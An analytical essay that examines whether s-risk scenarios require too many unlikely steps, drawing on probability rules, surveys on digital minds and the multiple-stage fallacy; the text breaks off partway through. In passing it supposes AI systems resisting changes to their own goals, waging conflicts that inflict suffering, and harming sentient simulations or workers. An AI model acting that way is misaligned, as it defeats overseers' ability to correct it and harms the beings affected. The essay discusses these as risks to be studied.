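# Do astronomical suffering scenarios need too many unlikely steps? How to judge the argument

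## What the critique claims and the background it needs

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. In *A typology of s-risks*, Tobias Baumann (2018) reserves the term for amounts several orders of magnitude above all current suffering, so even today's factory farming falls short. The scenarios writers discuss therefore involve very large populations. Most also involve space settlement or digital minds. Space settlement is the lasting expansion of a civilization, biological or artificial, beyond Earth. Digital minds are minds that run on computers and may or may not be able to suffer.

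David Althaus and Lukas Gloor set out the idea in its current form in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). Max Daniel introduced it to newcomers in a conference talk, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), and Baumann sorted the scenarios into types. By 2025 the term "s-risk" appeared in general surveys of AI risk such as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Writers still define it differently, and the definition they choose affects how probable an s-risk seems.

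Baumann divides s-risks into incidental, agential and natural types. Incidental s-risks are side effects. For example, an advanced AI system might simulate huge numbers of people to learn about human psychology, without caring whether they suffer. In an agential s-risk, somebody causes the suffering on purpose. One side in an escalating war might threaten a worst-case outcome to make the other side yield, and then carry out the threat. Natural s-risks arise without any agent. The standard example is wild animals on many planets, living with hunger, disease and predation as they do here. (If people carried the animals there, Baumann would class the result as incidental.) He worries least about the natural type, because nobody has observed alien life and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* also uses this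 division, as does *S-risks*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

### The critique in premises

Many people who hear these scenarios doubt them because they think too much would have to go wrong together. Their doubt can be written out as the following argument.

1. A future with astronomical suffering would need several steps, 1 to n, and all of them would have to hold. A critic might list five: civilization survives, it settles space, it builds digital minds, those minds can suffer, and nobody with the power to stop their suffering does so.
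2. Each step is uncertain.
3. The probability that all the steps hold is the product of their probabilities.
4. That product is negligible.
5. Negligible risks should not guide priorities.

It follows that s-risks should not guide priorities.

This version of the critique is a reconstruction, because no critic seems to have written down the whole chain of steps and multiplied their probabilities. People mostly raise the doubt in passing, in a few sentences of a longer piece or in a forum comment, and some of the clearest statements come from people who go on to reject it.

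Premises 1 to 4 produce an estimate, and premise 5 supplies the rule the critique needs for acting on it. People often compare risks by expected harm, the probability of an outcome times its size, so even a very unlikely outcome can have a large expected harm if its size is astronomical. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* illustrates the problem with a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks the philosopher Pascal for 100 dollars and promises him an infinite sum tomorrow. Unless the chance that the stranger is honest is exactly zero, the expected gain favours paying, which seems absurd. One way out is to treat extremely small probabilities as zero. The Center accepts that this may be the only sane policy, but it requires someone to choose a threshold, such as one in a million, a billion or a trillion, and any choice looks somewhat arbitrary. Premise 4 therefore has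 no fixed meaning until the critic defines "negligible".

### Who makes it, and in what words

80,000 Hours, which ranks s-risks below its top priorities, gives two reasons why their probability might be low enough to set aside. People would have strong incentives to prevent such suffering, and agents generally seem to pursue happiness and avoid suffering, a "deep asymmetry" that might keep the risk low. In the reconstruction above, both reasons apply to the last step, where nobody intervenes, and to any step where somebody has to cause the suffering. Neither reason makes space settlement less likely, and 80,000 Hours thinks settlement is likely at some point if humans don't go extinct.

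The incentive argument is strongest when the victims, or people who care about them, hold some power. They hold very little in the case of factory farming, which 80,000 Hours lists with slavery and wild animal suffering as precedents against the argument. 80,000 Hours says it does not know how likely s-risks are, but guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself, which is part of why it gives extinction more attention. This is a weaker claim than premise 4, because a risk can be far smaller than the risk of extinction without being negligible.

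Forum discussions are blunter. In *Why are we so complacent about AI hell*, a thread among people in the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good), the person who started the discussion reports having heard three versions of "too unlikely":

- S-risks are simply unlikely.
- S-risks are less likely than extinction, perhaps a tenth as likely, and therefore not a priority.
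- People find it hard to motivate themselves to work on anything other than the most probable future, even when a slightly less probable one would be much worse.

Only the unqualified claim that s-risks are unlikely resembles premise 4. The thread's author responds to the comparison with extinction by saying that a tenfold difference in probability settles nothing unless one also considers how much worse the outcome would be. The author admits to having no answer to the point about motivation, which may well explain why few people work on the subject but gives no reason to think s-risks are improbable.

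Other participants in *Why are we so complacent about AI hell* give reasons. One participant, who is quite concerned about s-risks, describes what seems to be the most common reason. If one picked an AI's goal at random, astronomically bad outcomes would be "only a very tiny slice" of the possibilities. Astronomically good outcomes would be a tiny slice too, but powerful intelligences are already trying to bring those about. This argument estimates the probability of the outcome directly, without breaking it into steps. The estimate depends on how one weights the possible goals, which nobody in the thread specifies, and developers do not pick an AI's goals at random.

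Another participant sees no realistic scenario in which an AI would be motivated to produce suffering, and thinks that producing a lot of it by accident is also a "narrow target". But they think human sadists will likely torture digital minds for fun, and they rank s-risks second among all causes. So someone can doubt some s-risk scenarios without doubting the whole category.

The closest the thread comes to premise 1 is a question about conflict. Someone asks how a fight between AI systems could lead to mass suffering, since a machine that cares only about paperclips would not mind a threat to torture simulated people. The thread's author concedes the point and says the worry is about systems whose goals are close to human values but don't match them. A critic can fairly count this as one more step in the scenario, because the target of the threat has to care whether simulated people suffer.

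In *How likely are s-risks*, a question-and-answer thread about AI, one respondent reports a similar and common view that s-risks are very unlikely compared with either extinction or success in giving AI the right goals. The respondent says this view arose when people pictured advanced AI as a machine that maximizes a single quantity. Mass suffering then seemed to require a freak accident in which developers gave the machine a goal of caring about humans but with the sign reversed, so that it pursued the worst outcome for them. Any other failure would just kill everyone. The respondent no longer thinks such a reversal is the only way mass suffering could happen, and worries more about an obedient AI in the hands of a sadist.

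Among the defenders who state the objection in order to answer it, Daniel states it most fully. In his talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he begins with the gut reaction that the idea is absurd, since humans can't yet send anyone to Mars. He then gives a better argument: a universe full of suffering is a rather specific outcome, so it seems extremely unlikely unless someone deliberately aims for it, and hardly anyone would. Daniel agrees that such evil intent is very unlikely but denies that s-risks need it. He also names the technologies he thinks matter most: artificial sentience, meaning machines that can have experiences such as suffering, and superintelligent AI, which would open the way to space settlement. These are recognisably steps in a chain, but Daniel considers both plausible on grounds that have nothing to do with s-risks.

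In a Q&A on s-risks, Baumann (2017) distinguishes two objections. The first is that s-risks are far-fetched. The second accepts that humanity will develop advanced technology but holds that the future will be good anyway, because people care at least a little about suffering and technology will make it easier to avoid. These objections lower the probability of different steps, so a critic who relies on the second needs a further argument to claim that the technology is also unlikely. Baumann adds that the steps required depend on the scenario. Spreading wild animals to other planets, for example, would require neither AI nor digital minds.

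It is hard to say how many people reject work on s-risks because of this critique. In *AMA Tobias Baumann, Center for Reducing Suffering*, a public question session, Baumann guessed that disagreements about values matter more than disagreements about facts. He thought someone who shared his factual beliefs but gave more weight to happiness would probably not make s-risks a top priority. If he is right, settling how likely s-risks are would change fewer minds than either side might hope.

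### Three rules of probability

Premise 3 rests on the **multiplication rule**:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is a conditional probability, the probability of B assuming that A has happened. For example, *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) expresses the chance that a civilization at humanity's stage will expand across the cosmos as a product, q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, with one factor for each challenge on the way. In the two-factor version, q₁ is the chance of surviving until the necessary technology exists, and q₂ is the chance of expanding, given survival.

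Suppose, for illustration, that q₁ is 80% and q₂ is 50%. The chance of expansion is then 40%. Someone who forgets the words "given survival" and estimates the overall chance of expansion will use 40% for q₂ instead of 50%. Multiplying that by the 80% chance of survival gives 32%, which is too low because it counts the risk of dying out twice.

The probability that **at least one** of several events happens is 1 minus the probability that none does. If an outcome has three independent routes, each with an illustrative probability of 5%, the chance that none comes about is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 85.7%, so the chance of at least one is about 14.3%. If the routes always occurred together or not at all, it would be only 5%. In the usual terms, given in the EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a risk is conjunctive if several conditions must hold at once, and disjunctive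 if any one of several is enough. A conjunctive risk is never more probable than its least probable condition, and a disjunctive risk is never less probable than its most probable one. Real risks can mix the two. Defenders of work on s-risks rely heavily on disjunctive arguments.

Finally, **added detail can never raise a probability**. Every case in which A and B both hold is a case in which A holds, so P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A). Daniel's talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk opens with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. A digital copy of a person, Greta, refuses to work as a virtual butler, so an operator named Matt speeds up her time until she experiences months of solitary confinement in a few of his seconds. Daniel says this is virtually certain not to happen. Each extra detail, such as the white egg-shaped gadget that houses Greta, can only make the story less probable,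 even if it makes the story feel more real.

A defender should therefore not raise a probability estimate just because a scenario is vivid. The critic also should not treat the story's improbability as strong evidence against the broad claim that some digital minds will suffer on a huge scale, because that claim does not require Matt or the gadget.

### Five steps at 30%

Suppose each of the five steps under premise 1 has a probability of 30%, a figure chosen only to show the arithmetic. If the steps are independent, meaning that learning whether some of them hold doesn't change the probability of the others, the probability that two steps both hold is 9%. It falls to 2.7% for three steps, 0.81% for four, and 0.24%, or roughly 1 in 400, for all five. The critique gets its force from how small the combined probability can be even when no single step looks outlandish.

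The result depends on what the 30% means. If each figure is already conditional on the earlier steps, 0.24% is correct whether or not the steps are independent. If each is the probability of that step considered by itself, the five figures only limit the answer to between zero and 30%, and it reaches 30% when the steps always happen together. Assuming independence would again give 0.24%, but that is a poor assumption for this list, since a civilization that has died out will not settle space.

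A probability of 0.24% is also not obviously negligible. It is more than two thousand times as large as one in a million, the least strict cut-off the Center for Reducing Suffering mentions. A critic using this method would need twelve independent steps at 30% each, or five at about 6% each, to get below one in a million.

To judge the critique, we therefore first have to specify which outcome is at issue and which steps it actually requires. We can then estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and add up the probabilities of the separate routes to the outcome. People make systematic mistakes with both chains of steps and lists of routes, so anyone relying on the total should first know the experimental evidence on such judgements. The total should also allow for uncertainty and for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong, and then be checked against precedents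 and published estimates. Comparing s-risks with other priorities is useful only after that.

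## Stating the outcome and listing the steps it needs

Counting the steps to an s-risk requires a definition of the term, and writers use at least three. Daniel uses two in a single talk. In one, an s-risk would bring severe suffering across the cosmos, far more than has ever occurred on Earth. In the other, the suffering has to be significant relative to expected future suffering. Other writers, including 80,000 Hours when it guesses at probabilities, mean a future worse than extinction. The labels used here are "historical", "relative" and "worse-than-extinction", in that order.

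### How the definition sets the length of the chain

The historical definition is the easiest to meet, at least for a civilization that has spread through space. One forum commenter points out that an intergalactic civilization could meet it by using 0.01% of its resources for programs that contain suffering, such as nature simulations or extremely realistic video games, even if the rest went to whatever one likes best.

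Farmed animals give a sense of the scale. According to DiGiovanni, the meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and by 2020 the figure was about 70 billion. If it rose in a straight line, the average was 40 billion a year and the total over those fifty years about 2 trillion. In a purely illustrative case, a civilization has settled one galaxy of 100 billion stars, and 0.01% of its star systems each contain a copy of Earth's 2020 meat industry. Those 10 million systems would together kill 700,000 trillion animals a year, or 350,000 times Earth's fifty-year total.

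The figure of 2 trillion deaths leaves out fish, wild animals and every year before 1970, and deaths are only a rough measure of suffering. But even if the true total for Earth's history were a million times larger, the galaxy would pass it in about three years. So once a civilization has settled a galaxy, very little more has to go wrong to meet the historical definition.

That is also the main complaint against it. Another commenter imagines a civilization around most of the stars in reach, in which one person in 100 billion gets a headache each year. The headaches combined could exceed all the suffering in Earth's history, although most people would call this future a utopia. Daniel's word "severe" rules out the headaches, but not another example from the same debate, a future with 10²⁵ miserable beings and 10³⁵ happy ones, or one miserable being for every ten billion happy ones. The commenter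 objects that a term covering both this and a universe of torture is no longer useful for identifying which risks matter.

The relative definition is meant to exclude such cases. Expected future suffering is the amount in each possible future multiplied by that future's probability, summed over all of them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a civilization will devote all its resources to suffering, and that other futures contain hardly any. The expected amount is then about 1% of the maximum. A civilization that devotes 0.01% of its resources to suffering would produce only about a hundredth of that, which few people would call significant. The relative definition therefore adds a step to the chain, because suffering has to take up a sizeable share of the civilization's activity.

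However, critics who persuade people that the worst future is very unlikely also make it easier for milder futures to qualify, because they lower the expected amount of suffering. If everyone accepts that the worst future has a one-in-a-billion chance, the expected amount falls to a billionth of the maximum. A future with 0.01% of the maximum suffering then contains 100,000 times the expected amount.

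For a future to be worse than extinction, its good parts must also fail to make up for its bad ones. Daniel mentions a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness, and accepts that moral views differ on how to judge it. This universe is probably better than an empty one for someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, but worse for someone who thinks no happiness can compensate for extreme suffering. On the second view, the extra condition barely lowers the probability of the outcome, so two people could agree on every fact about the future and still disagree about how probable a future worse than extinction is.

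The steps below lead to the historical outcome in Daniel's version, with severe suffering. The relative definition also requires a large share of resources, and the worse-than-extinction definition also requires an unfavourable balance of good and bad.

### Survival of a technological civilization

A technological civilization has to last long enough to carry out the remaining steps, but it doesn't have to be human. DiGiovanni notes that if AI systems permanently took power from people, those systems might cause s-risks themselves. Human extinction therefore wouldn't always prevent an s-risk.

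A survey about digital minds provides some indirect evidence on this step. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people with expertise in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields when the first digital mind would arrive. The obstacle participants mentioned most often was a catastrophe happening first, but their median probability for digital minds by 2100 was still 65%. Anyone who gives that answer must think civilization is at least 65% likely to last long enough to build them.

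The remaining steps could also still happen if civilization recovered from a catastrophe. One forum writer guesses that there is a roughly 80–90% chance that a pandemic or nuclear war would only delay space settlement, since survivors would still have domesticated crops and already-mined metals. The writer admits to relying mostly on other people's judgement here.

A gloomier argument starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no alien civilizations when one could spread across the Galaxy quickly by astronomical standards. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) suggests that civilizations may die out or fall back to a pre-technological state before they spread. By its calculation, civilizations lasting between about 5,000 and 100,000 years could exist one after another, or even overlap, without detecting each other.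 This is weak evidence that humanity will end early, because the silence has other possible explanations, such as civilizations choosing not to communicate. Even if humanity lasted only 5,000 years, that would be ample time for any route to the outcome that people or machines could complete on Earth.

### Space settlement

The largest scenarios require settlement to reach other stars, which seems physically possible. A craft travelling at the speed of New Horizons, the probe that flew past Pluto, would take about 100,000 years to reach the nearest star, but designers have proposed tiny laser-driven probes that could get there in decades.

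Those travel times come from a sceptic, Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*. He argues that the most mundane explanation of the Fermi paradox is probably the right one. He suggests that the Galaxy may hold a modest number of civilizations, at a rough guess about 100,000, and that they all reach a technological limit not enormously far beyond ours. They could send out probes, including self-copying ones, but they stop before covering much of the Galaxy because each new star system teaches them less and a vast number of intelligent machines might turn on their makers. Corbet adds that energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979, so a civilization with a stable population may feel little pressure to harness whole stars.

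Corbet says the weakest step in his argument is that either civilizations must be close enough together for explorers to meet others and lose interest, or every civilization must decide against self-copying probes. One exception among 100,000 civilizations could settle the Galaxy. He also assumes that the benefits of going come from scientific knowledge sent home. An AI that wanted more energy and computing power would still have a reason to go to its ten-thousandth red dwarf.

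According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), once machines can design, build, launch and repair probes, each extra probe becomes cheap, while a backup against extinction remains as valuable as ever. Automation therefore strengthens the motive to settle space. But older civilizations should then have sent probes too, and there is no clear evidence of any. The paper's preferred explanation is that no such civilization arose near enough to reach us, which would leave humanity's own chances of settling space unchanged.

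Much of the other scepticism concerns human bodies. Holden (2025), in *Spaceborne and spaceborn*, treats a pregnancy during interplanetary flight as a chain of stages that must all succeed, from fertilization to the development of the newborn, each with its own probability. Cosmic rays are the main hazard. *Technologized Reproduction in Space* lists other possible problems, such as lower sperm counts and disrupted menstrual cycles, and notes that researchers don't know whether sex in space is possible. Scientific American suggests that cancer risk or the effects of microgravity could each rule out space settlement, and doubts that there is an economic case for living on another world. The essay *2025: A Space Absurdity* (2025) likens faith in space colonization to belief in a flat Earth.

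These are good reasons to doubt that families will soon live on Mars, but they have little bearing on settlement by machines, which don't depend on pregnancy and can be switched off during a long voyage. A critic who gives this step a low probability because of human biology has estimated the chance of human settlement, which most of the routes don't require.

Settlement may not be necessary. One participant in Caviola and Saad's survey reasoned that if a digital mind needs about as much computation as a human brain, 10¹⁵ operations a second, a trillion of them need 10²⁷. The world may well have that much computing power by the time somebody builds the first digital mind. A trillion suffering minds would be about 14 for every land animal the meat industry killed in 2020. That is appalling, but it falls short of Baumann's "several orders of magnitude" unless the minds run much faster than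 ours or suffer more intensely. Without settlement, then, the outcome could only barely meet the definition.

### Digital minds that can suffer

This step requires somebody to build a computer system that has experiences, and some of those experiences have to be bad. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey were fairly confident about the first condition, with median estimates of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, 73% that anyone will ever create them, and 50% that it will happen by 2050. These estimates cover only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity to fare well or badly.

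Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that already study digital minds, and they warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take the idea seriously. The AI research and policy experts gave a median estimate of 50% for 2040, while the professional forecasters, of whom there were only seven, gave 15%. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) reports a larger survey, of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public, which found median estimates of 25–30% for AI with subjective experience by 2034. These fall between the smaller survey's 20% for 2030 and 40% for 2040, even though the larger survey didn't require participants to be specialists in digital minds.

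*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports another survey, in which Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers asked which groups contain some conscious members. Only 39% of respondents selected future AI systems, and 6% selected current ones. These results seem to show more scepticism, but the survey had no option for people who were unsure, and someone who thinks machine consciousness is 40% likely might well not select future AI systems. The 39% is a share of people, so it cannot go into the chain as a probability.

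The participants who thought digital minds possible often appealed to what brains do rather than what they are made of. In one argument, artificial parts that do the same work gradually replace the parts of a brain. If only living tissue can be conscious, experience must disappear at some point while thought and behaviour carry on as before, which seems implausible. The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects the argument's conclusion. According to *Artificial Persons* (2026), he holds that consciousness depends on the causal powers of biological mechanisms, so computation alone cannot produce it. If he is right, adding computing power will not complete this step.

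Evidence about existing systems doesn't decide between them. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), an early attempt to combine many indicators of consciousness, finds evidence against consciousness in 2024 language models. That evidence is much weaker than the evidence against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, and on some theories it favors consciousness. The evidence about the 2024 models covers one generation of one kind of machine, whereas the s-risk scenarios span centuries and include brain simulations.

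Even a conscious machine might be unable to suffer. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) sets out four conditions that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger says must all hold for a system to suffer. The system must be conscious, have a model of itself, have states that feel bad, and have what he calls transparency, which roughly means that it takes its model of itself for reality and cannot see it as a model. If engineers could reliably leave out any one of the four, artificial suffering would not occur. A critic may fairly count these conditions as several steps rather than one. But this helps the critic's argument only if someone leaves out at least one condition in every system that matters, and nobody yet knows how to check for any of the four with confidence.

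### Very large numbers

Digital minds could multiply quickly because software is easy to copy. Caviola and Saad asked participants to assume that machine learning produces the first digital mind by 2040. The median estimate was that digital minds would then take five years to reach the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans, and ten years to reach that of a trillion. A few people expected it to take centuries, and the mean for a trillion was almost 500 years, excluding those who answered "never".

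Shiller (2026) used a different method in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* and got smaller numbers. He estimated how many systems people would want for each use, such as virtual friends and secretaries, and checked the result against trends in chip production. He expects there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. He counts systems by outward traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence, and leaves open whether they feel anything, so some or all of them may be unable to suffer.

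His central estimate also falls far short of an astronomical population. He thinks demand will limit most uses, since each person wants only so many virtual friends. Simulations and office work have no such limit, and they dominate his average because their numbers become enormous in a few unlikely scenarios. Survey participants mentioned other constraints, including energy, capital, regulation and public opposition.

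Biological suffering on an astronomical scale would have to be spread across many planets. DiGiovanni cites an estimate that the Milky Way may have billions of planets that could sustain life, though no one knows how many have beings that can feel.

### Values or conflicts that permit suffering, and why evil intent is optional

The last two steps concern what the powerful want and whether anyone can later change course. Daniel argues that evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of the risk, because accidents and conflicts could also cause suffering on this scale. This argument is a reply to the objection that somebody would have to aim for such suffering.

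In both of his accidents, suffering is a by-product. In one, the first generation of sentient machines is "voiceless", able to suffer but not to say so in words, and developers might run very large numbers of them without noticing their suffering. The other involves an AI with a pointless but harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, the standard example. It might run simulations that contain sentient beings, to learn about production or to estimate how likely it is to meet aliens. It might also create worker programs that learn from pain, much as people learn not to touch a hot plate.

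Conflict can also cause suffering without sadism. When agents compete for the same resources, each may do harm to gain an advantage, even if all of them dislike suffering. Daniel returns to his *Black Mirror* example, in which Matt torments the digital copy to make her obey and places no value on her pain in itself. He also gives wars and factory farming as real-world examples of great suffering without evil intent.

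Daniel's argument succeeds against the claim that somebody must want the suffering. But each of his alternatives has its own conditions, and the argument doesn't make those easy to meet. A voiceless generation must be sentient, unable to complain, and treated carelessly. The participants in Caviola and Saad's survey mostly expected a sizable number of digital minds to claim experiences or rights without prompting, which counts against voicelessness. But they also expected the public to underestimate how much such minds can suffer, and a machine whose complaints are ignored is hardly better off than one that can't complain.

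The paperclip maker's simulations must be detailed enough to contain experience, and the paperclip maker must have no way to get the same information with fewer resources. DiGiovanni similarly concedes that s-risks involving digital workers are unlikely by default if it turns out to be very easy to design minds that do the work without suffering, because even slight concern would be enough to prevent it. If designing such minds is hard or takes many resources, some of the agents in power may not bother.

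Caviola and Saad asked people what the overall welfare of digital minds would be ten years after the first one appeared. Of the 52 who answered, 20% expected it to be negative, and the median answer was slightly positive. Optimists thought that builders would design minds to be happy, that happy minds might work better, and that digital minds could alter themselves to avoid misery. Pessimists pointed to neglect, mistreatment and painful training. A positive total doesn't rule out an s-risk on the historical definition, though, because a very large number of minds could suffer even if most were happy.

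Daniel draws a stronger conclusion than his examples support. He argues that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, because they need only technology that people worried about AI already expect. But both of his accidents require artificial sentience, whereas an AI can kill everyone without any machine being conscious. DiGiovanni, who also wants more work on s-risks, considers the worst of them much less likely than human extinction.

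### Persistence

Persistence means that the suffering lasts long enough for the total to become astronomical. It might not, because a civilization that causes mass suffering by accident could notice and stop. The time needed depends on how many minds are suffering. In the galaxy imagined above, the total took only three years to pass a generous estimate of all the suffering in Earth's history, but a trillion minds on one planet would need far longer.

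DiGiovanni gives two reasons to expect that a bad state could last. An AI judges its plans by its current goals, so it will tend to stop anyone, itself included, from changing those goals. And if civilizations settle distant stars before they have thought their values through, the distances will make it hard to agree on reforms later. As evidence on the other side, health and life satisfaction rose over the last few centuries, and people extended moral concern to more and more beings. But this happened in societies where people could argue and change their minds, so it is weak evidence about a future where a single AI has fixed its goals permanently.

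### Seven routes and the steps they need

Each scenario in the literature needs some steps more than others. The table marks a step "needed" if the route fails without it, and "helpful" if it would add to the scale or probability but something else could take its place. These markings are judgements about the mechanisms DiGiovanni describes for all seven routes.

| Route | Survival | Space settlement | Digital minds that can suffer | Very large numbers | Permissive values or conflict | Persistence |
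|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited digital workers | needed | helpful | needed | needed | needed | helpful |
| Detailed simulations | needed | helpful | needed | needed | needed | helpful |
| Wildlife spread to other planets | needed | needed | not needed | needed | needed | needed |
| Cruel or retributive rulers | needed | helpful | helpful | needed | needed | helpful |
| Conflict between AI systems | needed | helpful | helpful | needed | needed | helpful |
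| Near misses in alignment | needed | helpful | helpful | needed | needed | helpful |
| Existing suffering on other planets | not needed | not needed | not needed | needed | not needed | helpful |

The scenarios involving digital workers and simulations depend most heavily on machine sentience. For example, a civilization might simulate the evolution of other intelligent species to help it avoid a clash with them. If the simulation is faithful enough, generations of simulated animals starve and flee as real ones do, and the operators may leave this in because removing it would make the simulation less accurate or take more effort.

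Spreading wildlife to other planets requires a civilization that seeds them and either doesn't mind what happens to the animals or values untouched nature more than their welfare. DiGiovanni thinks the incentives for this are relatively weak. Animals would need a long time to evolve or spread across each planet, but the civilization only has to survive until it finishes seeding them.

Cruel rulers, AI conflict and near misses each require either digital minds or space settlement, although both are marked only "helpful". The victims could be digital or biological, but with neither digital minds nor space settlement there would be too few of them. The three routes differ in how the harm becomes deliberate. A ruler may enjoy cruelty or want to punish enemies without limit. AI systems that fail to reach a compromise may inflict suffering as a tactic, although all sides would have preferred a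 deal. In a near miss, developers try to align an AI, that is, to give it the goals they intended, but the result is close to the target and disastrously wrong. DiGiovanni mentions a harmless precedent at OpenAI, where a bug led a language model to maximize the outputs that people had rated poorly instead of minimizing them. An AI that is indifferent to suffering has no such reason to produce it, so the near-miss route requires developers to have almost succeeded.

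Unlike the other scenarios, suffering that already exists on other planets needs nothing from us. It does need many planets with sentient animals, a condition that has no column of its own. Corbet argues that if the Galaxy contains a modest number of civilizations, it should contain a large number of planets with some form of life. A critic who relies on his sceptical view to rule out space settlement therefore strengthens the case for natural suffering elsewhere. But a civilization that never leaves home could do nothing about that suffering, so this route gives little reason to make s-risks a priority.

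No row exactly matches the five steps that the critic listed under premise 1. The exploited workers row comes closest, but those workers could exist in vast numbers on Earth, without settlement, and the wildlife route doesn't need digital minds. Settlement, digital minds and large numbers also aren't three separate steps, because the first two are the main ways of getting the third. Nearly all the routes do require a surviving technological civilization, very large numbers of victims, and values or conflicts that let the suffering happen. If one of these is missing, most of the routes fail, which limits how much a long list of routes can add to the total probability.

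The relative definition can add space settlement as a fourth requirement shared by almost every route. If galaxy-sized futures account for most expected suffering, a disaster confined to one planet is too small by comparison to qualify. The critic's chain is then longer than it appears in the table.

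## Estimating each step given the earlier ones

A forecaster estimating the probability of a step has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the first step is space settlement and the second is that somebody builds digital minds that can suffer. A civilization that has spread to other stars has probably had advanced AI for a long time, so the probability of the second step may be well above the forecaster's overall estimate for such minds.

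It helps to consider the different ways the earlier steps could have happened. Suppose, for illustration, that if anyone settles space, there is an 80% chance that AI systems do most of the work and a 20% chance that people do it with simpler machines. If the probability of digital minds that can suffer is 45% in the first case and 20% in the second, their probability given space settlement is 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 20%, or 40%. The order of the steps doesn't affect their combined probability, because P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(B) × P(A given B), but one order may be much easier to think about.

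Even professional forecasters get this wrong. The standard example comes from an American election.

### Nate Silver's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", about Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination for president. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire (the first states to vote), winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chances at 2%. As Morris (2016) recalls, Silver's team at the website FiveThirtyEight compared Trump with Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, two earlier candidates whose campaigns had failed.

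By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures gave him a 50% chance of passing each of the remaining two, and so a 25% chance of winning the nomination. Prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, put his chance at 75%, and he went on to win.

Trump's win alone doesn't show that 2% was too low, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Arbital accepts that a low estimate may have been reasonable in August 2015, and objects mainly to the 25%. Silver's chain implied that even if Trump survived the scrutiny and outlasted most of his rivals, he would have no better than an even chance at each remaining stage, and by March people with money at stake clearly disagreed.

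Silver later wrote that he had made a big mistake. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him as saying that 2% or 5% was too low but that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. He also admitted that his early forecasts hadn't come from a statistical model, as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed about the missing model and added that clear signs had long pointed towards Trump.

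A modest change at each stage is enough to get from Silver's first number to his second. If every stage has a probability of 68–73% instead of 50%, the product is 10–15%. But using one figure for all six stages hides the differences between them. Suppose Trump's chance was 12.5% at the start and 75% after four stages. The first four stages then had a combined probability of about 17%, an average of 64% each, while the last two averaged 87%. So a low estimate in August and a high one in March can both be right, provided that passing the early stages makes the later ones easier. *Did data journalism lose*, a post on the same Princeton election site as Wang's, gives one reason the later stages became easier: by January 2016 Trump had lasted so long that the party's nomination rules favoured him.

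### What Yudkowsky thinks goes wrong

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used Silver's article to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone splits an outcome into many stages, gives each a probability, multiplies them and gets a misleadingly small number. Yudkowsky thinks several things go wrong:

1. People multiply the absolute probability of each stage instead of its probability given the earlier ones. Silver certainly knew the rule, but when he thought about the delegate count he was probably still picturing the Trump of August 2015.
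2. People who do try to use conditional probabilities don't adjust enough. Watching a candidate win four stages against expectations makes an observer rethink the whole race, and merely supposing that he wins them has a weaker effect.
3. Some stages may be unnecessary because there is a way round them. Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the party convention, never took place.
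4. People tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale, so almost anything looks unlikely after enough stages.
5. A sceptic who wants a low number has a motive to list more stages.

The preference for middling probabilities can by itself make the final estimate far too low. If a claim with a true probability of 90% is split into 24 stages, each stage needs a probability of about 99.6%, which few people would be willing to give. Someone who gives each stage 95%, which already sounds confident, ends up with 29% for the whole claim.

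Arbital adds that people who have read about overconfidence are especially vulnerable. In late March 2016, the market's 75% must have implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Both figures would have sounded rash without a market to back them up. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should reason this way, and calls it "a doomed methodology".

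If he is right, the critique of s-risks faces a serious problem, especially in its longer versions. A critic would need about a dozen steps with a probability of 30% each, and it is hard to list that many without including some that make each other more likely.

### In defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post in which Jeff Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics will work. Cryonics means freezing people when they die, in the hope that later technology can revive them. Yudkowsky called the post an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) answered him point by point.

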